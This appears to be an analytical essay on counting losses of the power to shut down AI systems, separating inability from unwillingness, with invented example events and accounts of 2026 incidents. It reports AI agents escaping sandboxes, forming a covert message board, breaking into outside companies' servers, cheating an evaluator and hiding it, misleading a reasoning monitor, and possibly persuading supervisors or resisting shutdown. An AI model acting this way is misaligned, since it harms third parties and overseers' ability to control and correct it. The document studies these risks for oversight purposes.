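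The director would fail this review even if no hospital had run out of insulin. However, a manager could answer every warning carefully, pass the review, and still reach the wrong conclusion. A review of procedure doesn't quite establish whether a stop was necessary. Reviewers would have to judge that separately, using only the evidence available at the time.

Reviews also tend to follow visible harm. If the system had never used its access to the accounts, probably nobody would have investigated, and the director's refusal to read the report would not have been counted. The total would depend partly on how many inquiries governments opened. To capture some of the less visible cases, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI supervisors record their own decisions not to act and submit them to review. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years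 and never used its strongest power.

#### When a parliament accepts the risk

Reviewers can say how dangerous the system was, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger a country should accept in return for a reliable supply of medicines. If they counted a vote to keep the system as a failure, they would be replacing the public's tolerance for risk with their own.

The metric could exempt decisions by elected bodies that had seen the relevant evidence. The exemption should not apply if the health service had hidden the security report from parliament, because the vote would not show that anyone had accepted the risk. Even an informed vote gives no say to some of the people the system could harm, such as those in other countries.

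A trigger agreed in advance is the most practical starting point for an annual count, because analysts can apply it without waiting for an inquiry. They could add independent reviews of a random sample of serious warnings, including those not followed by harm, to find cases where people avoided making any judgement.

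## The case for two separate figures

A count that leaves out unwillingness misses the cases where nobody would use a working switch. If the count combines unwillingness with inability, engineers and lawmakers can learn little from the total about what to fix. An analyst could avoid both problems by publishing separate figures for the yearly number of losses from inability and from unwillingness.

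A single figure would make two countries look alike even if they needed different remedies. Suppose each country expects to lose the power to shut down an AI system twice a year. In the first, 1.8 of those losses come from systems that copy themselves faster than anyone can respond, so the country needs better monitoring and tighter limits on where models can run. In the second, 1.8 come from companies that wait too long to use switches that work. New hardware would do little there, and the government might achieve more by paying for backup services or giving a regulator the power to order a stop.

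Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar view of AI catastrophes in general. They distinguish misaligned systems, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which may have different causes and need different safeguards. These can interact, but they don't think that justifies "collapsing them into one universal risk equation". Their categories don't correspond exactly to inability and unwillingness, since an organisational failure could involve either.

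### A rule for assigning events

To assign an event, an analyst looks at the whole stop window, from the moment a stop first became warranted to the moment it could no longer work, and applies this rule:

- If no effective stop existed at any point in the window, the event counts as inability, whatever people wanted.
- If an effective stop demonstrably existed and people held it back for one of the four causes of unwillingness, the event counts as unwillingness.
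- If nobody tried to stop the system and the evidence cannot show whether a stop would have worked, the event is unresolved.

Good-faith errors, such as misreading an alarm, go in a separate column. Inability comes first because motives make no difference if every attempt to stop the AI would have failed.

The best evidence that a system could have been stopped is a recent shutdown that worked, either on the same system in a drill or on an identical system elsewhere. Logs can also help if they show that the whole system was still running on machines its operator controlled. A manufacturer's assurance that the switch would have worked is not enough. A failed attempt at the end of the window does not prove inability either, because an earlier attempt might have succeeded.

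The table applies the rule to ten invented events over five years. In each, people permanently lost the ability to stop a system that had met a trigger agreed in advance. The electricity supplier's blackout would not qualify, because the switch still worked afterwards.

| | What happened | Did an effective stop exist? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent copies itself to rented servers in four minutes, and staff need ten to respond | No | Inability |
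| 2 | A system copies itself in secret for months, and its owner later admits he would never have stopped it | No, because nobody could have noticed in time | Inability |
| 3 | Managers see an agent preparing to copy itself but let it run for three weeks to finish a contract, and it escapes | Yes, staff had halted it in a drill that month | Unwillingness |
| 4 | Two firms must both cancel a system's access keys, and each waits for the other until the system has keys of its own | Yes, logs show that cancelling both would have worked | Unwillingness |
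| 5 | An operator orders a stop at the first warning, but copies survive elsewhere | No | Inability |
| 6 | Nobody tries to stop a port's AI system, copies turn up abroad, and the logs that would date them are missing | Unknown | Unresolved |
| 7 | Staff misread an alarm in good faith, and the system spreads | Yes, they had a tested switch | Error |
| 8 | A system that controls satellites replaces the command codes within a second | No | Inability |
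| 9 | A minister puts off a stop until after an election, and the system copies itself abroad | Yes, a regulator had just halted an identical system | Unwillingness |
| 10 | A company ignores a warning and later says a stop would have failed, but it never tested one | Unknown | Unresolved |

These events give 0.8 losses a year from inability, 0.6 from unwillingness, 0.2 from error and 0.4 unresolved, or two a year in total. Since the unresolved events could belong to any of the other classes, the true figure is between 0.8 and 1.2 for inability and between 0.6 and 1 for unwillingness. Dropping the unresolved events would understate the total as 1.6 losses a year.

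Splitting the unresolved events in the same proportions as the rest would also be a mistake. People who don't want to stop a system are less likely to try, so unwillingness probably accounts for a larger share of the unresolved events.

The unresolved class gives companies a reason not to test their shutdown switches. A company that runs no drills leaves no proof that it could have stopped its system, so its refusals tend to be classed as unresolved. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring drills and publishing each company's unresolved events.

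### "Unwilling or unable" in international law

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, but national courts have priority. Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, requires the ICC to leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

The article sets a separate test for each. To decide whether a state is unwilling, judges ask whether it is shielding the accused, whether it has delayed without justification, or whether its proceedings lack independence or impartiality. Delay or bias counts only if it is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice. To decide whether a state is unable, judges ask whether its judicial system has collapsed or become unavailable, so that it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence, or otherwise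 carry out proceedings.

Judges can infer unwillingness from conduct, without a confession. An analyst of AI incidents could likewise infer it from a long, unexplained delay.

In a 2013 ICC ruling, judges applied the test for inability to Libya, which wanted to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of its former leader, in its own courts. The judges did not doubt that the government was doing everything it could to get custody of him. But a militia in Zintan was holding him, and Libyan law did not allow a trial in his absence while he was in the country at a known location. The government had also failed to find him a lawyer, and it could not interview two witnesses because they were in detention centres outside its control. The judges found Libya unable and said they therefore did not need to consider whether it was willing.

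The assignment rule uses the same order, although the judges had a simpler reason for stopping there, since either finding alone would have let the ICC keep the case. The appeal judges confirmed in 2014 that the ICC could hear it, but did not all agree on why. *ICC Appeals Chamber Confirms Admissibility of Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi Case* (International Justice Monitor, 2014) reports that the majority found Libya was not investigating the same case as the ICC. Judge Song thought it was, but concluded that the ICC could proceed because Libya could not obtain custody of Gaddafi.

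The Gaddafi case also shows that whether a case counts as inability depends on whose power an analyst considers. The judges asked what the government could do, and the government could not make the militia hand Gaddafi over. If an analyst considers everyone in Libya who could have acted, the obstacle looks like divided authority, because the militia could have handed him over on any day it chose. Two analysts could therefore count a similar AI event under different figures.

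The ICC also has a counterpart to the unresolved class. In its *Judgment on the Appeal of Mr. Germain Katanga against the Oral Decision* (2009), the appeal judges held that the question of unwillingness or inability does not arise when a state has taken no action. The ICC can then take the case if it is serious enough. *The principle of complementarity in practice* (2003), a paper by experts advising the court's prosecutor, had already treated inaction as logically distinct from both unwillingness and inability.

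A state cannot block an ICC case by doing nothing, and an operator likewise should not be able to keep an event out of the total by never attempting a stop. The ICC does not have to determine why a state failed to act, because the legal result is the same whatever the reason. For AI, the remedy depends on the reason, so an event whose reason is unknown should be investigated further.

The experts recommended different responses to the two problems, which supports the argument that inability and unwillingness need different remedies. The prosecutor could agree to divide the work with a state that war had left unable to try those most responsible, but should be ready to take over if there were signs that a state's proceedings were not genuine. However, Article 17 sets tests for individual cases and does not require an estimate of how often each problem occurs.

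### Borrowers who cannot pay and borrowers who will not

Economists who study mortgages have tried to estimate how often each kind of default occurs. When house prices fell in the 2008 financial crisis, many Americans owed more than their homes were worth, and some stopped paying. Lenders and governments wanted to know whether these borrowers had run out of money or had decided the house was no longer worth paying for, which economists call strategic default.

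Earlier studies estimated that between 30 and 70 per cent of mortgage defaults were strategic. In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) put the share at 6 per cent among defaulters who owed more than their house was worth. They attributed another 70 per cent of these defaults to a setback such as a lost job, which would have caused the default even if the house had kept its value. The remaining 24 per cent would not have happened without both the setback and the fall in value.

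Ganong and Noel linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million borrowers. They could not observe every setback, so they used a comparison group of people who defaulted although their homes were worth more than their loans. These borrowers had nothing to gain by choosing to default, so Ganong and Noel assumed that a setback had caused them to. Their incomes fell sharply before they defaulted. Incomes fell almost as much among defaulters who owed more than their homes were worth, which suggests that most of them had also had a setback.

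In an invented example, monthly incomes fall by $1,000 more in the comparison group than among underwater borrowers in general, and by $940 more among underwater defaulters. Dividing 940 by 1,000 suggests that a setback was necessary for 94 per cent of the underwater defaults and that the other 6 per cent were strategic.

The comparison group also helps explain why earlier estimates were so high. One common method classed a default as strategic if the household's income seemed to cover its spending and mortgage. In survey data, 39 per cent of underwater defaulters met this criterion, but so did 37 per cent of defaulters in the comparison group, who had no strategic motive. Many of the defaults that looked like a refusal to pay were probably due to hardship that the method missed. For instance, a household's yearly income can look sufficient even if it had no money in the month it missed a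 payment.

An analyst who finds a working switch that nobody used could make the same mistake about AI. Staff who run experimental systems with no customers might be a useful comparison group here too, because they lose little by stopping them. If they miss warnings about as often as staff at commercial companies do, most of the failures at those companies are probably due to error rather than reluctance.

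This method needs many cases, though. In a survey with only 244 defaulting households, Ganong and Noel's main method could not rule out that none of the defaults were strategic, or that all were. Permanent losses of the power to shut down AI would be far rarer than missed mortgage payments, so analysts would probably have to study delayed shutdowns that ended without such a loss, which should be more common.

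### When a delay lets a system escape

The main objection to separate figures is that each kind of failure can turn into the other. If managers refuse on the first day to stop a system that is trying to copy itself, they may be unable to stop it by the twentieth.

Suppose that a system refusing to shut down, but still within reach, has a constant chance of spreading beyond reach, at a rate of h per day. The chance that it has escaped after T days is 1 − e^(−hT). At a rate of 0.001 per day, a refusal lasting 20 days gives about a 2 per cent chance of escape. At 0.01 per day, the chance is about 18 per cent after 20 days and reaches one half after about 69 days. An analyst could multiply the chance by the number of such refusals in a year to find how much they add to the yearly frequency of escape.

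These rates are invented, and a real rate would probably change over time. It might rise as a system gained access to more machines, making the later days of a delay more dangerous than the earlier ones, or fall if staff tightened security during the delay.

The assignment rule can handle delay because it covers the whole stop window. If managers could have stopped the system on the first day and chose not to, the loss counts as unwillingness even if every attempt on the twentieth day would have failed.

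An analyst can also separate out the risk that no decision could have removed. Suppose that even willing managers would need one day to stop the system and that the escape rate is 0.01 per day. The chance of escape on that day is about 1 per cent, and this risk is due to inability. If the managers then wait another 20 days, their unwillingness adds about 18 percentage points.

However, engineers could cut those 18 points to about 2 by making it ten times harder for the system to spread, even if the managers stayed just as reluctant. An analyst can therefore still assign the event to one figure despite the delay, but the delay weakens the claim that each figure has its own remedy.

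### When people lose the skills to take over

People who rely on AI may also lose the skills they would need without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop, but it suggests that doctors' unaided performance can decline within months.

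Those doctors could still switch the AI off if they had to. Their patients would then be worse off than before the centres adopted it, which is a reason to hesitate. Losing the skills to do a system's work therefore tends to increase unwillingness before it increases inability.

Losing skills leads to inability when the lost skills are the ones needed to shut the AI down. Suppose an electricity supplier dismisses the engineers who know how to disconnect its AI system from the grid. Five years later the system becomes dangerous, and nobody left at the company can disconnect it in time. Under the assignment rule this is inability, because nobody had an effective way to stop the system once stopping it was warranted. But the cause was an earlier decision to save money, made when the system seemed safe.

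The figure for inability would therefore include some losses that began with economic choices. Regular practice and a few experienced engineers might have prevented these losses, but better switches would not have. An analyst should record lost skills as a cause, as well as whether the loss is classed as inability or unwillingness, so that a government doesn't respond to every rise in inability by buying hardware.

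The change may also remain reversible for a long time. An organisation that has lost some skills but could retrain its staff within the stop window still has an effective stop.

### When an AI system persuades people not to stop it

A system might also create unwillingness by persuading people to leave it running. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that a misaligned AI could influence its auditors' judgement. Their experiments tested more ordinary persuasion, in almost 19,000 text conversations where AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy or raise money for charity.

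The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They were also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from how much information the models can produce. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing which claims were false. If the same holds for supervisors, a company could restrict a suspect system to short, slow replies while it decides whether to stop it.

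Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for shutdown than for elections, because a system might only need to delay a shutdown decision by a few days to escape.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

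The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40 per cent of those assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. An AI system at work might have more chances, because its supervisors may discuss its performance with it every day. But they would probably notice if it openly argued against being switched off.

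Neither experiment involved people deciding whether to stop an AI system. Supervisors may know more about the subject than the participants did, and they can check what a system says against other evidence. The results show that AI can change people's minds in conversation, but not how often it could persuade supervisors not to stop a system when they should.

Persuasion could also lead to inability. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to plan for advanced systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. A manager who agreed to such a request might later find that the off switch no longer worked.

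Persuasion is harder to classify than delay. If the system hides a danger too well for anyone to notice, that still suggests inability, and if people accept false information from it in good faith, that suggests an error. But if it reminds managers how much revenue a shutdown would cost and they leave it running for that reason, the loss counts as unwillingness, because the system has only strengthened a motive they already had.

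To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need records of what the system said and what its supervisors knew. Without them, the analyst may have to leave the event unresolved. The analyst should also note when a system influenced the decision, whichever class the event falls into. Otherwise, if models became more persuasive, the figures might show only that people were making more errors or becoming more reluctant.

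### Remedies that overlap

Despite the objection, separate figures are still useful as a record of what happened, because an analyst can assign each event to one class and note how one kind of failure led to another. They are less reliable for estimating how many losses each remedy would prevent.

The mortgage estimates have the same limitation. By Ganong and Noel's figures, removing every setback would prevent 94 per cent of underwater defaults, and removing the fall in house values would prevent 30 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some defaults needed both causes, and removing either cause would prevent those defaults.

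Seven of the ten events in the table count as inability or unwillingness. Strict limits on copying would have prevented five of the seven, including three cases of inability (events 1, 2 and 5) and two of unwillingness (events 3 and 9). Prompt use of the available switches would have prevented events 3, 4 and 9. Together the two remedies would have prevented six events, not eight, because either one would have prevented events 3 and 9.

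A government with money for only one remedy would do better to choose the limits on copying, even if it cared most about unwillingness. Those limits would have prevented two of the three losses from unwillingness, as well as three from inability. The government could not learn this from the two figures alone. Analysts would also need to estimate how many of the recorded losses each remedy would have prevented.

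## Whether AI systems have been impossible to stop

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail, nobody permanently lost the power to stop a system. People were late to stop the systems because they had not noticed the problem or had not understood how serious it was. The clearest example of inability, however, is a developer that publishes a model's weights and can never recall the copies.

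### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its new models on difficult hacking exercises, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. Each AI agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped these sandboxes and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

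The trouble began during training, in sandboxes that shared an internal service for supplying software packages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found notes there and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

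On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation that were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

The agents' activity overwhelmed the service on 4 July. Staff took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had identified, then restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, so erasing the old messages in the clean-up did not change what the model had learned from using them.

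The agents then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service. None of these intrusions improved the agents' scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200.

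Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruders were AI agents it could switch off. Hugging Face had no way to switch them off, though it could secure its servers.

Agents running on a different research model then turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage to regain administrator access to the package service. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led staff to investigate. They discovered what the agents had done and began stopping the evaluations. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation from running, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July they had shut down the research model's whole family and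 locked away its weights, apart from one little-used version that they found and shut down on 29 July.

### Why the OpenAI case was not inability

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the Hugging Face incident. The agents sent commands to other companies' servers, but the models producing those commands ran in OpenAI's own research environment, where staff could end the evaluations. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

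The incident would not count towards the loss-of-shutdown metric, because OpenAI regained control. But protecting Hugging Face would have required stopping the agents before 11 July, when they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Two weeks earlier, the on-call staff had advised against a stop.

OpenAI does not explain that advice in its entry for 27 June. The staff may have underestimated the danger, which would be an error, or been reluctant to interrupt the work, which would be unwillingness. Error fits the evidence better, because the company's security leaders still did not understand the message board a week later. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

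The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the incident on 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The incident could meet this definition because OpenAI did not reliably constrain its agents, even though it could stop them. The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

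Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The dates support them on whether the agents could have been stopped, because OpenAI could have ended the activity six weeks before anyone entered Hugging Face if the team that saw the first signs in May had reached the right people. But oversight depends on what people can see, and the panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. If agents became so good at hiding that no reasonable monitoring could catch them in time, the same kind of incident would count as inability.

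### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

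In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the package registry's security systems removed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped on its own. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck.

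The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

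Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to end it. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. These cases are therefore closer to error than to inability, which would require that nobody could have noticed in time. The malicious package is a partial exception, because ending the run after Claude had published it would not have removed it from the registry or from the systems that had installed it.

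On 3 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of one of its tests, which began on 25 July. The next day it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design in that test, unlike in Anthropic's.

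Meta's models hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed its Gemini models entered real companies' systems during tests.

The table covers the incidents for which OpenAI and Anthropic have published dates. The OpenAI case appears as two episodes because staff intervened twice.

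| Incident | Did an effective stop exist? | How long before people used it | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first message board | Yes, staff took the shared service offline on 5 July | About 40 days after a team saw the first signs, and 8 days after the security alert | Staff did not understand the signs, and advised on 27 June that no stop was needed |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, staff began ending the evaluations on 19 July | 11 days after the agents regained internet access, but about a day or less after the alert | Nobody noticed |
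| Anthropic, three incidents | Very probably, since Anthropic could halt all such tests within a day | Up to three months, by which time the runs were over | Nobody noticed |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Very probably, for the same reason | About seven months from the run to its discovery | Nobody noticed |

No row shows people trying to halt an AI system and finding that they could not. The closest case is OpenAI's first clean-up, which failed at keeping the system stopped, the last of the six steps of a shutdown. It failed because OpenAI restarted the evaluations itself, not because the agents kept running against its wishes.

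### Published weights

OpenAI could block access to its research model because it held the weights. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If Moonshot discovered the model was dangerous, it could stop running it on its own computers, publish a warning and release a safer version. But it could not delete the copies other people had saved or make anyone install the replacement.

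Ted Lieu, a US congressman who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, says open-weight models are hard to regulate because people can take a published model and change whatever they want, so there is little point in asking the developer to fix it. He says the bill, as currently written, would not affect such models.

Once a model is published, its developer can no longer stop every copy, but each operator can still switch off its own. Suppose a hospital runs a downloaded copy on its own servers and the model begins to alter patients' records. The hospital can shut it down in minutes without Moonshot's help. It may have more control than a customer who depends on a developer's servers, because it can keep the model running if the developer withdraws it. Being able to keep a model running matters to some governments. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack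 raises alarms* (2026) reports growing concern abroad about Washington's apparent control over American models used by the rest of the world.

Once someone else has a copy of a published model, the developer alone is unable to stop it. Stopping it might still be possible in principle if every operator switched off their copy. If operators knew of the danger and kept the model running for profit, the failure to stop it would be unwillingness. In practice, nobody has a full list of the people who hold a popular model, and some of them may have downloaded it to misuse it. A government could act against operators within its borders, but not so easily against those abroad.

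Publishing a model's weights should not by itself count as an event in the loss-of-shutdown metric. If it did, the total would rise with every open release, including releases of models that nobody ever needs to stop. Under the assignment rule, the stop window opens only when a stop becomes warranted. If the window opens after publication, the developer's loss of the power to shut down the model counts as inability, but an analyst should record the earlier choice to publish as the cause.

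Such cases may become more serious as open models improve. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. An operator of an open-source model could end a similar incident on its own machines, but nobody could take the model out of circulation afterwards.

### Whether models can copy and sustain themselves

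A model that its developer keeps private could become just as hard to recall if it copied its weights to outside computers and kept running there. There is little direct evidence that models can do this unaided. The two self-replication studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had conflicting results, and they tested older models than those in the 2026 incidents.

The incidents offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of computers they had no permission to use, and they left behind access that later agents could pick up. Both abilities would help a model trying to sustain itself. Claude Mythos 5 did less well at supporting itself. It needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get money to pay for one. All of them failed, and it then found a free email provider. Anthropic reports that in the three incidents it disclosed in July,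 no Claude model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape its test environment.

These observations show that some of the skills needed for self-copying exist, but not whether a model could combine them and keep running for weeks while people looked for it. They did not test self-copying itself, because the agents were trying to solve exercises and had no need to keep running after the test.

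### What stopped incidents can show about stronger systems

The 2026 incidents are good evidence that developers could stop the systems they had at the time. At both companies, staff acted within about a day of understanding that something was seriously wrong. Nearly all the lost time came before anyone gave an order to stop, which suggests that improvements at that stage would help most.

These cases are weaker evidence about systems that try to avoid being stopped. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, and OpenAI's account of its shutdown mentions no agent resisting it. But the UN panel's preliminary report found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the news outlet Rudaw. Agents pursuing only a better test score may have had little reason to prepare for a shutdown, whereas a system with longer-term aims might start preparing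 as soon as it could.

A delay as long as the one in 2026 could also make a more capable system impossible to stop. Eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The agents spread across several groups of machines there in less than 13 hours. If a future system could copy its weights to computers outside its developer's reach as quickly, an alert after eight days would come too late, even if the staff were just as attentive and willing to act.

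Better monitoring would shorten the delay, but a model may be able to mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested its new monitoring tools on the July incidents and found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A second set of monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would not have flagged the malicious package because it was misled by Claude Mythos 5's repeated descriptions of its surroundings as simulated.

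The record also omits incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's first search missed an incident that was already in its files, and two of its victims did not know that anyone had broken in. A system that hid its activity well enough would be missing from the record for the same reason that it was hard to stop. The absence of known cases of inability therefore doesn't show that there have been none.

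Outsiders have examined only part of what is known. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. Their figures cover 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. Most of the decisions that allowed the agents to continue came before then, and what the public knows about them comes largely from OpenAI's own reports.

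The UN panel concludes that halting this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it does not take that uncertainty as a reason to expect control to last. It is concerned that safeguards designed now may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

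## When people held back a stop they could make

In the incidents of 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic acted soon after they understood what their models were doing. They had little to lose, because the models were solving exercises and no customers depended on them. People may be slower to act when stopping a model would cost them income or interrupt essential work.

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that a switch for a single site is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. But Vermeer believes companies would have little incentive to use one, since a shutdown would put them at a competitive disadvantage and disrupt their operations.

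Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could work only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. In principle, the system would then stop unless somebody kept it running. But a computer would have to send messages that frequent, and someone would still have to decide to turn that computer off.

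Vermeer's argument predicts behavior from incentives, so it needs checking against what people have done. The best evidence would be a case where people knew an AI system was dangerous, could shut it down, and stood to lose a lot by doing so. None of the cases below fully meets this description, but they can still show how long people take to give up a system they rely on and how much companies have been prepared to lose by stopping one.

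### How long the Pentagon took to give up Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, as Lyons-Burt reported in *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (2026). The order followed a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using them for any lawful purpose.

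Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it "effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But he gave Anthropic six months to hand its military services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

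Some civilian departments acted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was ending its use of Anthropic's products. The military took more than seven months. On 5 October, BBC News Mundo reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's AI tools.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the order |
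|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop, and the Pentagon gets six months | 0 |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives commanders 180 days | 7 |
| 2 April | She issues a second memo, which restarts the 180 days | 34 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies its contractors | 132 |
| 10 September | A senior official says that about 90 per cent of the work has moved | 195 |
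| 29 September | The final deadline passes | 214 |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped | 220 |

The military had come to rely on Claude. When the order came, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The armed forces were using Claude in the war on Iran, mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models, as Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

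Switching Claude off was quicker than rebuilding what people had built around it, which was most of the work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, who called swapping one model for another simple. But staff had to disconnect Claude from each program separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss those of its successor.

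Contractors might not know where they were using Claude, because their software could be built on other firms' products that depended on it, as Breaking Defense explained in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, and until 1 September to remove them.

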